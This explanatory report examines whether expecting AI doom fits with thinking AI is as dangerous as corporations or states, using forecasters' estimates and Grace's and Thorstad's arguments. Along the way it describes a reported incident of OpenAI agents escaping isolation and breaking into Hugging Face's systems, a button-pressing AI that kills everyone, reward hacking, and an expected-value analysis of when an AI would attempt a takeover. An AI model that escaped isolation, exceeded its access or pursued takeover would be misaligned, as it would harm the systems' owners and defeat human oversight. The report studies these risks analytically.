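# Whether AI doomerism is compatible with the view that AI is as dangerous as human organisations

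## What "doom" and "as dangerous as human organisations" mean

AI doomerism is the view that artificial intelligence (AI) is likely to lead to human extinction or another disaster from which humanity never recovers. In this report, "the parity claim" means the seemingly milder view that advanced AI is about as dangerous as human organisations. A human organisation is a lasting group of people that acts as a unit, such as a corporation, a state or an army.

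Whether someone who worries about AI as much as she does about a powerful state or a large corporation is a doomer depends on what doom is, how likely she thinks it is, and which organisations she has in mind. She might say she isn't a doomer because she lives under a state and buys from corporations without expecting either to kill her, or that she is because several states own nuclear weapons and could wreck civilisation with them.

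### Kinds of disaster

Extinction means that every human being dies, for example from a pathogen that someone designed with the help of AI.

Disempowerment means that humans lose control over their future, whether or not they die out. For example, AI systems might come to run the economy, the courts and the armed forces. People might still live in comfort, but their votes and protests would no longer change how any of these work.

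An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. It need not involve AI or kill everyone. *varieties of doom*, an essay on LessWrong (a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk), gives the example of a nuclear war that kills perhaps 95% of people. The survivors have no easily reached fossil fuels left, so they never industrialise again, and a small population lives on for tens of thousands of years before dying out. Permanent disempowerment usually counts as an existential catastrophe too.

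A lesser catastrophe is a vast disaster from which humanity can recover. One threshold forecasters have used is the death of a tenth of the world's population. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions and later scores them, asked about an AI-caused disaster of that size in the spring of 2026, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article (2026). Such a disaster would kill some 800 million people, but it would not be doom in the sense that most doomers intend.

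"Doom" is best kept for an existential catastrophe that AI causes, though everyday usage is looser. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the word as a catch-all that covers both people using AI to make weapons and AI systems escaping human control.

### P(doom)

P(doom) is a person's stated probability of doom. The notation seems to have started as shorthand on LessWrong, perhaps in a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler. Newspapers began using it in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and senior researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton began to warn the public.

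King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, urged people worried about AI to stop using the term, mainly because it has no fixed meaning. One speaker means the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, another means the chance within 80 to 200 years, and others mean the chance that, if somebody builds a superintelligence, everyone dies soon after. These probabilities depend on different disputed questions: whether today's language models can lead to human-level AI at all, whether human-level AI would quickly become far more capable, and whether anyone could give such a system acceptable aims.

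The forecasts that circulated in September 2026 support his point. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. A year earlier, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", but he didn't specify an event or a date. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, gave a conditional forecast without a number. He expects that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, they will permanently lose control of it, and then "most people could die".

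One person's probability of doom can vary widely depending on the event it refers to. In 2023 Christiano gave about 50% to humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% to an AI takeover. The figure also depends on whether the person has taken other people's opinions into account. Hinton has given 10–20% with everything considered, and more than 50% as his own independent impression.

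The condition matters just as much, and a little arithmetic shows how. If only a certain kind of AI could cause doom, then

P(doom) = P(that AI arrives) × P(doom, given that it arrives).

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, put his probability of catastrophe at around 20% in 2023. His inputs included a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better-than-even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity at scale. Multiplying those two gives more than 25%, so something else must have lowered his figure. A colleague who was certain that human-level AI would arrive within the decade, and gave it a one-in-five chance of ending in catastrophe, would also report 20%. She would disagree with Bengio about how soon the technology will come and how dangerous it will be, but neither disagreement would be visible from the number they share.

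Different definitions of doom can also make people who expect similar outcomes seem to disagree. A reader who replied to King's essay imagined two people, Alice and Bob, who both think AI is very likely to disempower humanity but unlikely to kill everyone. Alice counts disempowerment as doom, so she puts its probability at 90%. Bob says 5% because he counts only killing everyone. They mostly disagree about whether losing control is acceptable in exchange for the technology.

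The figures are also imprecise. If the odds behind a 10% estimate (1 to 9) could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the probability could be anywhere from about 1% (odds of 1 to 90) to about 53% (10 to 9). Axios observes that inside a laboratory a 10% P(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears it as if an aircraft maker had announced a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

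### Who counts as a doomer

"Doomer" is mostly a label people apply to others. TechTarget says the term "AI doomerism" emerged as talk of long-term risk intensified. It describes the term as referring to an especially extreme group among those worried about AI, and as more often an insult than a self-description. *some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends "AI pessimist" instead because it is plainer and less hostile. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, however, which introduces a set of interviews with worried researchers, uses the word matter-of-factly. AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* notes that outside AI the word can mean a fatalist about the climate or anyone gloomy about technology, which fits badly, since many AI doomers are optimistic about most other inventions.

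In its broadest use within AI, a doomer is someone who gives doom a high probability. *Varieties of doom* reports that its author used to give 12% in private and found that, at some point, people had settled on 10% as the threshold. Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, proposed finer bands, which AISafety.info reproduces. He calls people below 2% "AGI risk fractionalists", those from 2% to 20% "AGI-wary", those from 20% to 80% "AGI-alarmed", and those above 80% "AGI-grim". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. Someone at 12% is therefore a doomer by the 10% threshold but only "AGI-wary" in Bensinger's bands.

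A narrower use keeps the word for people who are nearly certain. The standard example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, the researcher who wrote the 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. The title is conditional, and people this pessimistic still campaign because superhuman AI might never be built. AISafety.info treats true fatalism about AI, the belief that extinction is inevitable and prevention pointless, as rare.

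"Doomer" can also describe someone's policy position rather than their forecast. US Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, and people who favour such a ban, or a halt to AI development, are often called doomers however likely they think catastrophe is. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, a hostile piece in a partisan newsletter, applies the label more broadly, to both activists who want AI stopped and Anthropic, which builds some of the world's most capable AI systems.

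A person's forecast of doom doesn't determine which policy she supports. *varieties of doom* illustrates this with the greenhouse effect. Someone in 1900 could have given it a 20% chance of ending in doom and still have refused to ban industrial machinery. Someone who puts the probability of doom at only 3% might want a ban because she thinks no benefit is worth a 3% risk of killing everyone. So the woman in the opening case could reject a ban and still be a doomer by her forecast, or support a ban without being one.

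### Misalignment, goals and superintelligence

Most arguments for doom start from misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues, without malice, aims its makers or users did not intend. Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, a 2013 blog essay, retells a scenario then in circulation. Designers want a machine that helps people, but nobody can define helping exactly, so they build one that seeks button presses, which people give it for correct answers. For a long time, the best way to earn presses is to give good answers. Once the machine is powerful enough, it gets more presses by killing everyone and setting up a device to press the button at high speed. Its goal had always differed slightly from what people wanted, but the difference did little harm while the machine was weak. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*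 recounts a real and far milder case. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) found a way to communicate when they should have been isolated from one another. They broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch.

A system is goal-directed if it acts to bring about an outcome fairly reliably across different circumstances. It need not understand what it is doing. Runciman (2023), in *The Handover*, uses the thermostat to separate acting from thinking, because it switches on the heating without knowing why. A thermostat is goal-directed within its tiny domain, since it responds to disturbances as different as a cold night and an open window, but it will not shut the window or stop its owner from cutting the power. Doomers have in mind systems that would get round a far wider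 range of obstacles, including human resistance. A related property is coherence, the degree to which a system's actions serve one consistent set of aims. A company has goals but lacks coherence if its sales staff promise what its engineers refuse to build.

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This definition compares the AI with individuals, but organisations can do things that no individual can, such as design an airliner. An AI that outperformed every individual might therefore still be less capable than a large firm. *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, a sceptic's polemic by Internet of Bugs, insists on this distinction. It grants that some AI might one day exceed every human at almost every mental task, but it finds no evidence that AI could become smarter than humanity collectively,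 and doubts that "smarter than humanity collectively" means anything measurable.

### Which organisations, and dangerous in what way

The parity claim is as vague as P(doom). Bakeries and nuclear-armed states are both organisations, so the claim means little until its holder specifies which organisations they mean. People who find it reassuring tend to picture an ordinary company overseen by courts and regulators. Runciman is thinking of larger bodies when he writes of states and corporations, "They have the power to kill us all," though he immediately adds that it has not happened yet. Saying that AI is as dangerous as the most dangerous organisations implies that it could kill us all, but leaves open how likely that is.

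Someone may even think AI is less dangerous than human institutions and still worry about doom. In another reply to King's essay, a reader used admittedly invented figures of a 5% chance that AI directly causes an avoidable doom and a 50% chance that humans cause doom with or without AI. Humans would then be ten times as dangerous as AI, but a 5% chance of doom is still large enough to worry about. The reader asked what single P(doom) someone with these estimates should report, and there is no obvious answer.

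On another reading, AI is dangerous because organisations wield it. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects to a debate that offers only apocalypse or redemption while data centres and AI weapons spread and executives grow rich. Someone who shares her priorities may say that AI worries her just as corporations do, and mean that it is the same worry. The parity claim proper, however, is that AI systems are a source of danger in their own right, comparable with organisations.

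### The comparison since 2012

People have compared AI to organisations for well over a decade and have drawn opposite conclusions. In 2012 Sebastian Benthall wrote on LessWrong that he was not particularly worried about runaway machine intelligence, because organisations were already superhuman and probably unfriendly intelligences and deserved more concern.

Quiet Babylon made a similar argument against the market the next year. After describing the machine that kills for button presses, the essay answers, "we already have one of those." It grants that firms that maximise profit have added a great deal of value to the world, but adds that they are also very good at securing what they need. It suggests that profit may long have been close to human welfare but not identical to it, and that the system is now strong enough for the difference to show. The essay calls these thoughts hasty and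 attaches "about a million caveats". It uses the structure of the misalignment argument to criticise corporations, and largely leaves open how dangerous AI itself is.

The fullest version is *The Handover*, by the Cambridge political scientist David Runciman. He argues that modern states, from the seventeenth century on, and later modern corporations are artificial agents that people built for their own convenience and that then remade human life. He calls this the First Singularity, after the futurists' word for the moment when machines transform the human condition. Under these agents, economies grew and life expectancy more than doubled, but they also produced world wars, colonial exploitation and environmental ruin. A *New Yorker* review, which Slashdot's *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines* quotes at length, likens Runciman's state to a general AI with many functions and his corporation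 to a narrow one with few. At best, the two balance each other and citizens keep a sense of control.

Runciman fears that states, corporations and thinking machines may come to cooperate with one another and leave people out, although a reader could conclude from this history that humanity has lived with powerful artificial agents before and can do so again. Blake Smith, reviewing the book in the *Literary Review*, found that the long view made AI look less radically new, though perhaps no less terrifying. Smith also noted Runciman's warning that humanity must act quickly while it can still constrain the technology.

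By 2026 the comparison between AI and human organisations had become partly literal. Singal describes AI agents that create subagents to divide up a job, forming a hierarchy much like that of a human organisation, "only much faster and more efficient than any human organization could be".

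## When the two claims are consistent

A person can consistently believe that AI will probably destroy humanity and that AI is as dangerous as human organisations. But if both beliefs are about the same disaster over the same period, she must also believe that organisations will probably destroy humanity, and few forecasters believe that.

A view counts as doomerism if it puts the probability that AI causes human extinction this century at or above some threshold, such as the 10% in *varieties of doom*. The parity claim is that organisations are about as likely to cause extinction this century without advanced AI, for example by fighting a nuclear war. With a 10% threshold, accepting both claims means putting the probability of extinction caused by organisations without advanced AI at about 10% or more.

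With t at 10%, someone who puts A at 12% and O at 11% can consistently hold both claims. If she also thinks that states and corporations are very unlikely to kill everyone, she has to give up one of the claims and accept either that AI is much more dangerous than organisations or that AI is also very unlikely to kill everyone.

How high O must be depends on how loosely she means "about". If she would still call AI and organisations equally dangerous when one is three times as likely as the other to cause extinction, O could be as low as a third of t. That is still a 3.3% chance that organisations kill everyone without any help from advanced AI. Counting both risks also raises her total estimate of the chance of extinction, which is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, if A and O are both 10% and independent.

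O has to exclude advanced AI because organisations will own and run most AI systems. If a state used AI to start a war that killed everyone, counting the war under both A and O would bring the two numbers closer without showing that AI is as dangerous as states are. Risks from AI may become hard to separate from other risks. Some of the forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it.

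The argument also needs to compare the same event for AI and for human organisations. Someone could put a 10% chance on AI disempowering humanity and a 10% chance on states driving humanity extinct without saying how likely states are to disempower humanity.

There are at least four ways to hold both claims without being a doomer about organisations. In each, "as dangerous as" compares something other than the total probability of extinction over the whole period.

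### Each AI system is as dangerous as each organisation

She may mean that one advanced AI system is about as dangerous as one nuclear-armed state. If there are far more AI systems than nuclear-armed states, AI as a whole could be far more dangerous than those states combined.

Suppose that each system has the same small chance h of causing extinction in any year, and that the systems' failures are independent. The chance that one system gets through one year without causing extinction is 1 − h. With N systems over T years, humanity has to get through N × T of these system-years, so the chance of extinction is

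1 − (1 − h)^(N × T).

Suppose h is 0.00001, or one in 100,000. Nine nuclear-armed states over 100 years make 900 state-years, and the formula gives a risk of about 0.9%. A thousand AI systems over the same century make 100,000 system-years, and the risk is about 63%. Just over a hundred AI systems would bring the risk to 10%.

The same arithmetic is familiar from nuclear risk. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* points out that the cumulative risk of nuclear use grows for as long as the weapons exist, even if the risk in each year stays low. It gives the example of a frequent flyer who has a 1-in-100 chance of a long delay on any flight. Over 100 flights, she is much more likely than not to have at least one long delay (the formula again gives 63%).

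The result for AI depends heavily on the doubtful assumption that failures are independent. Many AI systems are copies of one model, and different models may share training data and safety methods. If all thousand systems were copies that would either fail in the same year or not fail at all, the century would contain only 100 separate chances of disaster, and the risk would fall from 63% to about 0.1%. If they were copies of ten different models, the risk would be about 1%, much the same as for the nine states. States' failures aren't independent either, since a nuclear war usually needs two sides.

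Correlation makes extinction more likely, however, if no single system can cause it. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, suggests that whether AI systems could take over the world probably depends on how much mental work they can do in total and how much of it goes towards taking over. Suppose that extinction requires at least 100 of the thousand systems to turn on humanity in the same year, and that each has a 1% chance of doing so in any year. If they fail independently, about ten will turn in a typical year, and practically never a hundred. If they all fail together, there is a 1% chance every year that all thousand turn, which comes to about 63% over a century. The OpenAI agents that jointly broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are a small example of AI systems going wrong together.

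Someone who takes parity to be about single AI systems needs to say what counts as one system, how alike the systems are, and whether one system is enough to cause extinction.

### Parity is only the best guess

She may mean that AI will most likely be about as dangerous as organisations, while giving some weight to the possibility that it will be much worse. Her P(doom) has to account for both possibilities.

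For illustration, suppose she is 80% confident in parity, in which case the risk of extinction is 1%. She gives the other 20% to AI that is far stronger than any organisation, with a 50% risk. Her overall probability is then

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%.

She is a doomer by the 10% threshold, although she thinks parity is four times as likely as far stronger AI. The possibility of far stronger AI contributes 10 of the 10.8 percentage points. Her estimate would fall below 10% only if she gave that possibility less than about an 18% chance.

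Grace's own position is similar, though she gives no numbers. She objects to the standard case for doom partly because much the same reasoning would show that corporations are deadly. She still considers existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", because enough of the uncertainties might turn out to be dangerous, but she doesn't see how anyone would come to think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

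Forecasters' estimates also change with the kind of AI they are told to assume. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people estimated the chances of various global disasters. Just over half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two. The rest were experts in these disasters or in related fields. In a follow-up survey, reported in a summary the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar, the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but at 1% on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6% on the same assumption. These medians are all far below the 50% in the illustration, so most of these forecasters would have reached a much lower total.

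"Parity" is a misleading word for this position. If the woman in the illustration also puts O at 1%, she believes AI is nearly eleven times as likely as organisations to cause extinction. Anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention would need to know this ratio, but would not learn it from her best guess alone.

### Parity today and greater danger later

An AI doomer who says AI is as dangerous as human organisations may be talking about AI as it is now, or as it will be in a few years, and expect it to become more dangerous afterwards.

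Suppose AI and organisations each start with a 0.01% chance of causing extinction in any year, and that the chance stays the same for organisations but doubles every ten years for AI. After 30 years, the total risk is about 0.3% from organisations and 0.7% from AI, which many people would still call about the same. After 100 years, the totals are about 1% and 65%. The risk from AI might not keep doubling for so long, but the example shows that the early decades might be a poor guide to the later ones.

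The tournament's forecasts are a real but much milder example of this pattern. The superforecasters' median forecasts put extinction from AI at a tenth as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons by 2030 (0.0001% against 0.001%), three times as likely by 2050 (0.03% against 0.01%), and about five times as likely by 2100. The AI experts gave AI a 0.02% chance of causing extinction by 2030, and the nuclear experts gave nuclear weapons the same chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the nuclear results. By 2050 the figures were 1.1% for AI and 0.12% for nuclear weapons.

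A person with views like these could honestly say in 2026 that AI is no more dangerous than a nuclear-armed state. Someone who expects parity to last forever could say the same. They would disagree little about AI today but a great deal about whether to let companies build the AI of 2050.

### Parity in typical harm but not in the worst case

Someone who holds both views may think that a typical accident or abuse involving AI does about as much damage as a typical one involving an organisation, but that the worst AI disasters would be worse than anything organisations could cause.

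Suppose that AI systems and organisations each cause 1,000 serious accidents in a century, and that a typical accident kills a few hundred people. Each AI accident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, while each organisational accident has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. An insurer who set premiums from ordinary claims would charge the same for both, but the risk of extinction over the century is about 9.5% from AI and 0.1% from organisations. The two accident records would look alike until an extinction occurred, and there is a 99% chance that none of the first 100 AI accidents would cause one.

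The superforecasters held a version of this view. They gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years at some point before 2100, and AI only 2.13%. For extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, the order was reversed: 0.074% for nuclear weapons and 0.38% for AI. Dividing one median by the other suggests that they expected about one AI catastrophe in six to end in extinction, but only about one nuclear catastrophe in 54. (This is rough, because a ratio of two medians need not be any one person's ratio.)

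Their reasons help to explain the gap. A nuclear war between great powers would mostly hit the northern hemisphere, and nobody would have much reason to target the Arctic tundra or remote Pacific islands. Killing the people there would probably take a severe nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks out sunlight, and forecasters disagreed sharply about whether one would occur. Those worried about AI suggested that it might use up resources that humans need to survive, or alter the environment enough to make the whole planet uninhabitable, and living remotely would not protect people from either. Sceptics answered that millions of people live very remotely and that an AI would have little incentive to make the great effort needed to kill them.

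This position is consistent, but it depends on people being able to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. Ordinary accidents, however many there are, provide little evidence about that chance.

### Estimates for nuclear weapons and AI side by side

Nuclear war is the clearest case of an extinction risk that comes from organisations, since only states own nuclear weapons. Several forecasters have estimated both nuclear and AI risk, so we can check whether they consider AI as dangerous as human organisations.

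The best-known figures come from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. He gave "unaligned" AI a 1-in-10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the following 100 years, a hundred times the 1-in-1,000 chance he gave nuclear war. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said one reason he didn't rate nuclear war higher was that there was no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction.

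Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if his AI figure were three times too high and his nuclear figure three times too low, the risk from AI would still be about eleven times the nuclear risk. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that anyone can know such numbers even to within a factor of ten. It also points out that Ord never says exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. The term might include people misusing AI, or AI systems that make nuclear war more likely as a side effect of their intended job. In that last case, his figure for AI would include some of the risk of nuclear war.

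By 2024 Ord thought nuclear risk had gone up. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in two years, and he thought stockpiles would most likely grow. He found the changes in AI mixed. Leading systems were no longer agents trained to win games, and governments had begun to take the risk seriously, but the largest technology companies were now racing one another. He gave no new estimates but said none had changed much.

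The tournament's figures are much lower than Ord's, and much closer to parity.

| Forecaster | Event | Nuclear | AI | AI ÷ nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 0.1% | 10% | 100 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.38% | 5 |
| Experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.55% | 3% | 5.5 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | More than 10% of humanity dies, by 2100 | 4% | 2.13% | 0.5 |
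| Experts, 2022 | More than 10% of humanity dies, by 2100 | 8% | 12% | 1.5 |

In the expert rows, the AI estimates come from about 30 AI experts and the nuclear estimates from 13 nuclear experts, so the rows compare different people. With that caveat, the two groups put the risks from AI and nuclear weapons fairly close together for catastrophe but some way apart for extinction. Someone who says that AI is about as dangerous as nuclear-armed states could therefore cite the tournament's catastrophe estimates, but a critic could cite its extinction estimates against the claim.

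The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that tournament participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also gave higher ones, on average, for nuclear weapons and biological risks. So fear of AI and fear of organisations often go together, as they must in anyone who holds both claims. But a correlation doesn't make the two probabilities equal, and the AI experts' 3% estimate for extinction from AI was still several times what any group of experts gave for nuclear extinction.

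There are reasons to be wary of both groups. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The superforecasters had earned their reputations on questions about the near future. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, barely changed either side's views. Results so far give no clear reason to prefer one side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

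These forecasts date from October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and newer ones don't repeat the comparison exactly. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts for the chance of a nuclear war that kills at least 10 million people by 2045, and the median answer was 5%. Ten million people are about one in 800 of those alive, so this estimate is weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

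In May and June 2026, the institute's panel of experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median estimate was 10% for a catastrophe caused by AI and 15% for one from any cause. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median for AI was 2%. The institute also calculated how much of the total risk each expert attributed to AI. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress.

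The panel gave no separate figure for nuclear weapons, but these shares allow a rough comparison. If progress is rapid, AI is about twice as dangerous as everything else combined, so it must be more dangerous than nuclear-armed states. It is less than half as dangerous as everything else combined if progress is slow, and could then be about as dangerous as nuclear weapons. For these experts, whether AI and nuclear-armed states are equally dangerous may depend largely on how capable AI becomes.

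### What parity with nuclear weapons would imply for P(doom)

If AI were as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction this century, P(doom) in the sense of extinction would be 0.074% (about 1 in 1,350) on the superforecasters' figure and 0.55% (about 1 in 180) on the nuclear experts' figure. Earlier estimates collected by the institute, for nuclear extinction and similar outcomes over roughly a century, range from 0.005% to 1.58%. All these figures fall in the lowest of Rob Bensinger's bands, below 2%. To reach 10%, someone would have to believe nuclear extinction was about six times as likely as the highest of these estimates, and about 135 times as likely as the superforecasters did.

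A P(doom) this low can still justify a lot of worry. A 0.074% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to about six million expected deaths. The superforecasters acted on similar reasoning when the institute asked them to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers. They gave AI the largest share, although their median for extinction from AI was below 1%. They put nuclear risk first only in the survey after the tournament, when dividing $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody yet spent anything on prevention.

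The estimated risk from AI is much higher if a single AI system is as dangerous as a single organisation. Nine states own nuclear weapons. If each of a thousand independent AI systems were as dangerous as one of those states, the superforecasters' 0.074% would become about 8% for AI, and the nuclear experts' 0.55% would become about 46%. The thousand systems are again an illustration, and the result would be far lower if they were all copies of a few models.

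The two claims can also be consistent if organisations are held responsible for more than nuclear war. Besides his 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, Ord gave 1 in 1,000 each to climate change and other environmental damage, 1 in 30 to engineered pandemics, 1 in 50 to a group of other human-made risks such as lasting dystopias, and 1 in 30 to unforeseen human-made risks. These add up to about 9%, against 10% for AI. Attributing all of that 9% to organisations probably overstates their share, since a lone biologist might start a pandemic and nobody can say who would cause an unforeseen disaster. But someone who did so and accepted Ord's numbers would believe that AI is about as dangerous as human organisations and would also count as a doomer at the 10% threshold.

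## The case that AI will be about as dangerous as organisations and manageable

Corporations and states are far more powerful than any individual and often pursue goals that most people don't share, yet humanity has survived them and mostly benefits from them. Someone who expects AI to turn out similarly can take its dangers seriously and still put the probability of extinction well below 10%. One way to argue for this view is to show that the standard case for AI doom would also imply that corporations will doom humanity.

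### The case for doom, rewritten for corporations

Grace sets out the standard case in three steps.

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system will probably be goal-directed. Goal-directed systems are useful, so companies will want them, and training may produce them even when nobody intends it. A system that is only partly goal-directed may also come under pressure to become more so, because conflicts among its aims make it less successful by its own standards.
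2. The goals of these systems will probably lead to a future about as bad for humans as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to specify human goals exactly, or how to make sure that a system learns the goals its designers chose. Small differences could be disastrous, since most goals give a system some reason to control everything it can use.
3. If their goals are bad, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems could take control from humans. They might do so quickly, through superior technology and strategy, or gradually, by accumulating money and influence.

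Grace then replaces the AI systems in the argument with corporations and changes almost nothing else. Corporations pursue goals because it is profitable. Nobody knows how to write everything people care about into a company's aims. A company that aims only to maximise revenue might serve its customers well for years, until it is strong enough to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society. A large corporation also has more skill and money than any individual, so by the same reasoning corporations should take control of the future. Grace admits that a couple of parts of the argument don't apply to corporations (they aren't produced by machine-learning training, for example), but she doesn't think the argument depends on those parts.

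She agrees that the rewritten argument identifies real problems with corporations. But people don't generally think corporations will wipe out humanity, so an argument that supports that conclusion as easily as it supports AI doom "proves too much". It must contain a mistake or leave something out.

Corporations may be safe for reasons that wouldn't apply to AI. Grace mentions that they consist of humans, who can rein them in to some extent. An accountant can report her employer to the police, for instance. Grace also mentions that corporations may not be smart or coherent enough to destroy the world. She accepts that such differences might explain why they haven't destroyed us, but says the case for doom then has to include them. Its supporters would need to argue that AI systems will escape this kind of human influence, or will be smarter or more coherent than corporations. They would also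 need to argue that the difference is large enough to turn a manageable problem into extinction, and evidence could count against any of these claims.

Humanity's survival so far is strong evidence only against extreme pessimism about corporations. Suppose large corporations have existed for two centuries and had the same chance of ending humanity in each. Humanity would have had only a 1% chance of surviving both centuries if that chance were 90%, but an 81% chance if it were 10%. Grace's comparison is therefore a good reply to someone who thinks the standard argument makes extinction nearly certain, but a weaker reply to a doomer who puts the chance of extinction at 12%. That doomer could accept that AI is like a corporation and add that humanity has been slightly lucky.

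Grace still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, so she is between the doomers and the people who expect to manage AI much as they manage companies. If her comparison holds, she expects a world much like the present one, where large systems seek power, do things far beyond any individual's ability, and have goals that only partly overlap with people's. Humans and their organisations would keep the resulting problems more or less under control.

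### Why greater intelligence might not bring control

Grace doubts that a more intelligent system would overpower less intelligent ones, which is an assumption of the case for doom. Grace imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, a person of average intelligence in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob owes his power to knowledge that others have built up over generations, and to the banks and communications that let people work together.

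By the same reasoning, an AI system slightly smarter than any human would still be no match for a whole society. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people and several years to build the atomic bomb, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. A machine somewhat smarter than von Neumann might have sped the project up, but it couldn't have replaced everyone else.

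Intelligence is also only one source of power, alongside others such as money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty. Grace cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. An AI system might have none of these other advantages. It might own nothing and receive no wages, with the profits from its work going to its owner. Employers would also have a reason to keep it out of important jobs, since they couldn't be sure of its goals.

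These points are strongest for a small number of systems that are only slightly more capable than people. Grace guesses that AI will be better than humans at extracting information from humanity's shared knowledge and at coordinating, which are much the same advantages that Bob has over Alice. She also thinks that systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations could probably take over the world, but that systems that together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't. AI systems could also gain influence without legal rights if their owners found it profitable to let them spend money and make decisions.

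### Why most goals might not lead to a takeover

Even a very capable system might have no good reason to attempt a takeover. Grace says that controlling the universe would help her to find romance if she could do it without effort, but it would be so hard to achieve that trying is a laughable idea. An AI system that wanted to increase Amazon's market share might likewise do best by selling people more things. She grants that taking over would be easier for AI than for her, but asks whether it would be so much easier that it became the best plan.

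Whether an AI system has reason to attempt a takeover depends on how much of its goal it could achieve legally. Suppose it could achieve 90% by legal means. A takeover attempt would achieve 100% if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, because people would shut the system down. The attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 90%. But if legal means would achieve only 1% of the goal, any chance above 1% is enough. A system with a modest goal, such as keeping one shop profitable, would have little to gain from a takeover, but one with the goal of making as many paperclips as physically possible might have reason to attempt it even with a very low chance of success.

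The calculation assumes that the system considers every option, however outrageous, and judges it by how well it serves a single goal. Grace thinks many useful systems wouldn't do this. She describes a range from an ordinary thermostat, through one that also controls the windows, to a system that buys research, influences the culture and builds a mining empire, all to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Businesses want systems some way along this range, but a system at the far end would cause its owner expensive surprises well before it threatened humanity. Employers likewise often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

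Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easily confused. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second, which is stronger, is that many intelligent agents will therefore seek power. The case for doom needs the third and strongest claim, that they will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

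Some misalignment is therefore not enough for doom. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong in stranger ways. In one experiment, an agent that earned rewards for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. But he thinks that many of the known examples involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the misalignment a takeover would require.

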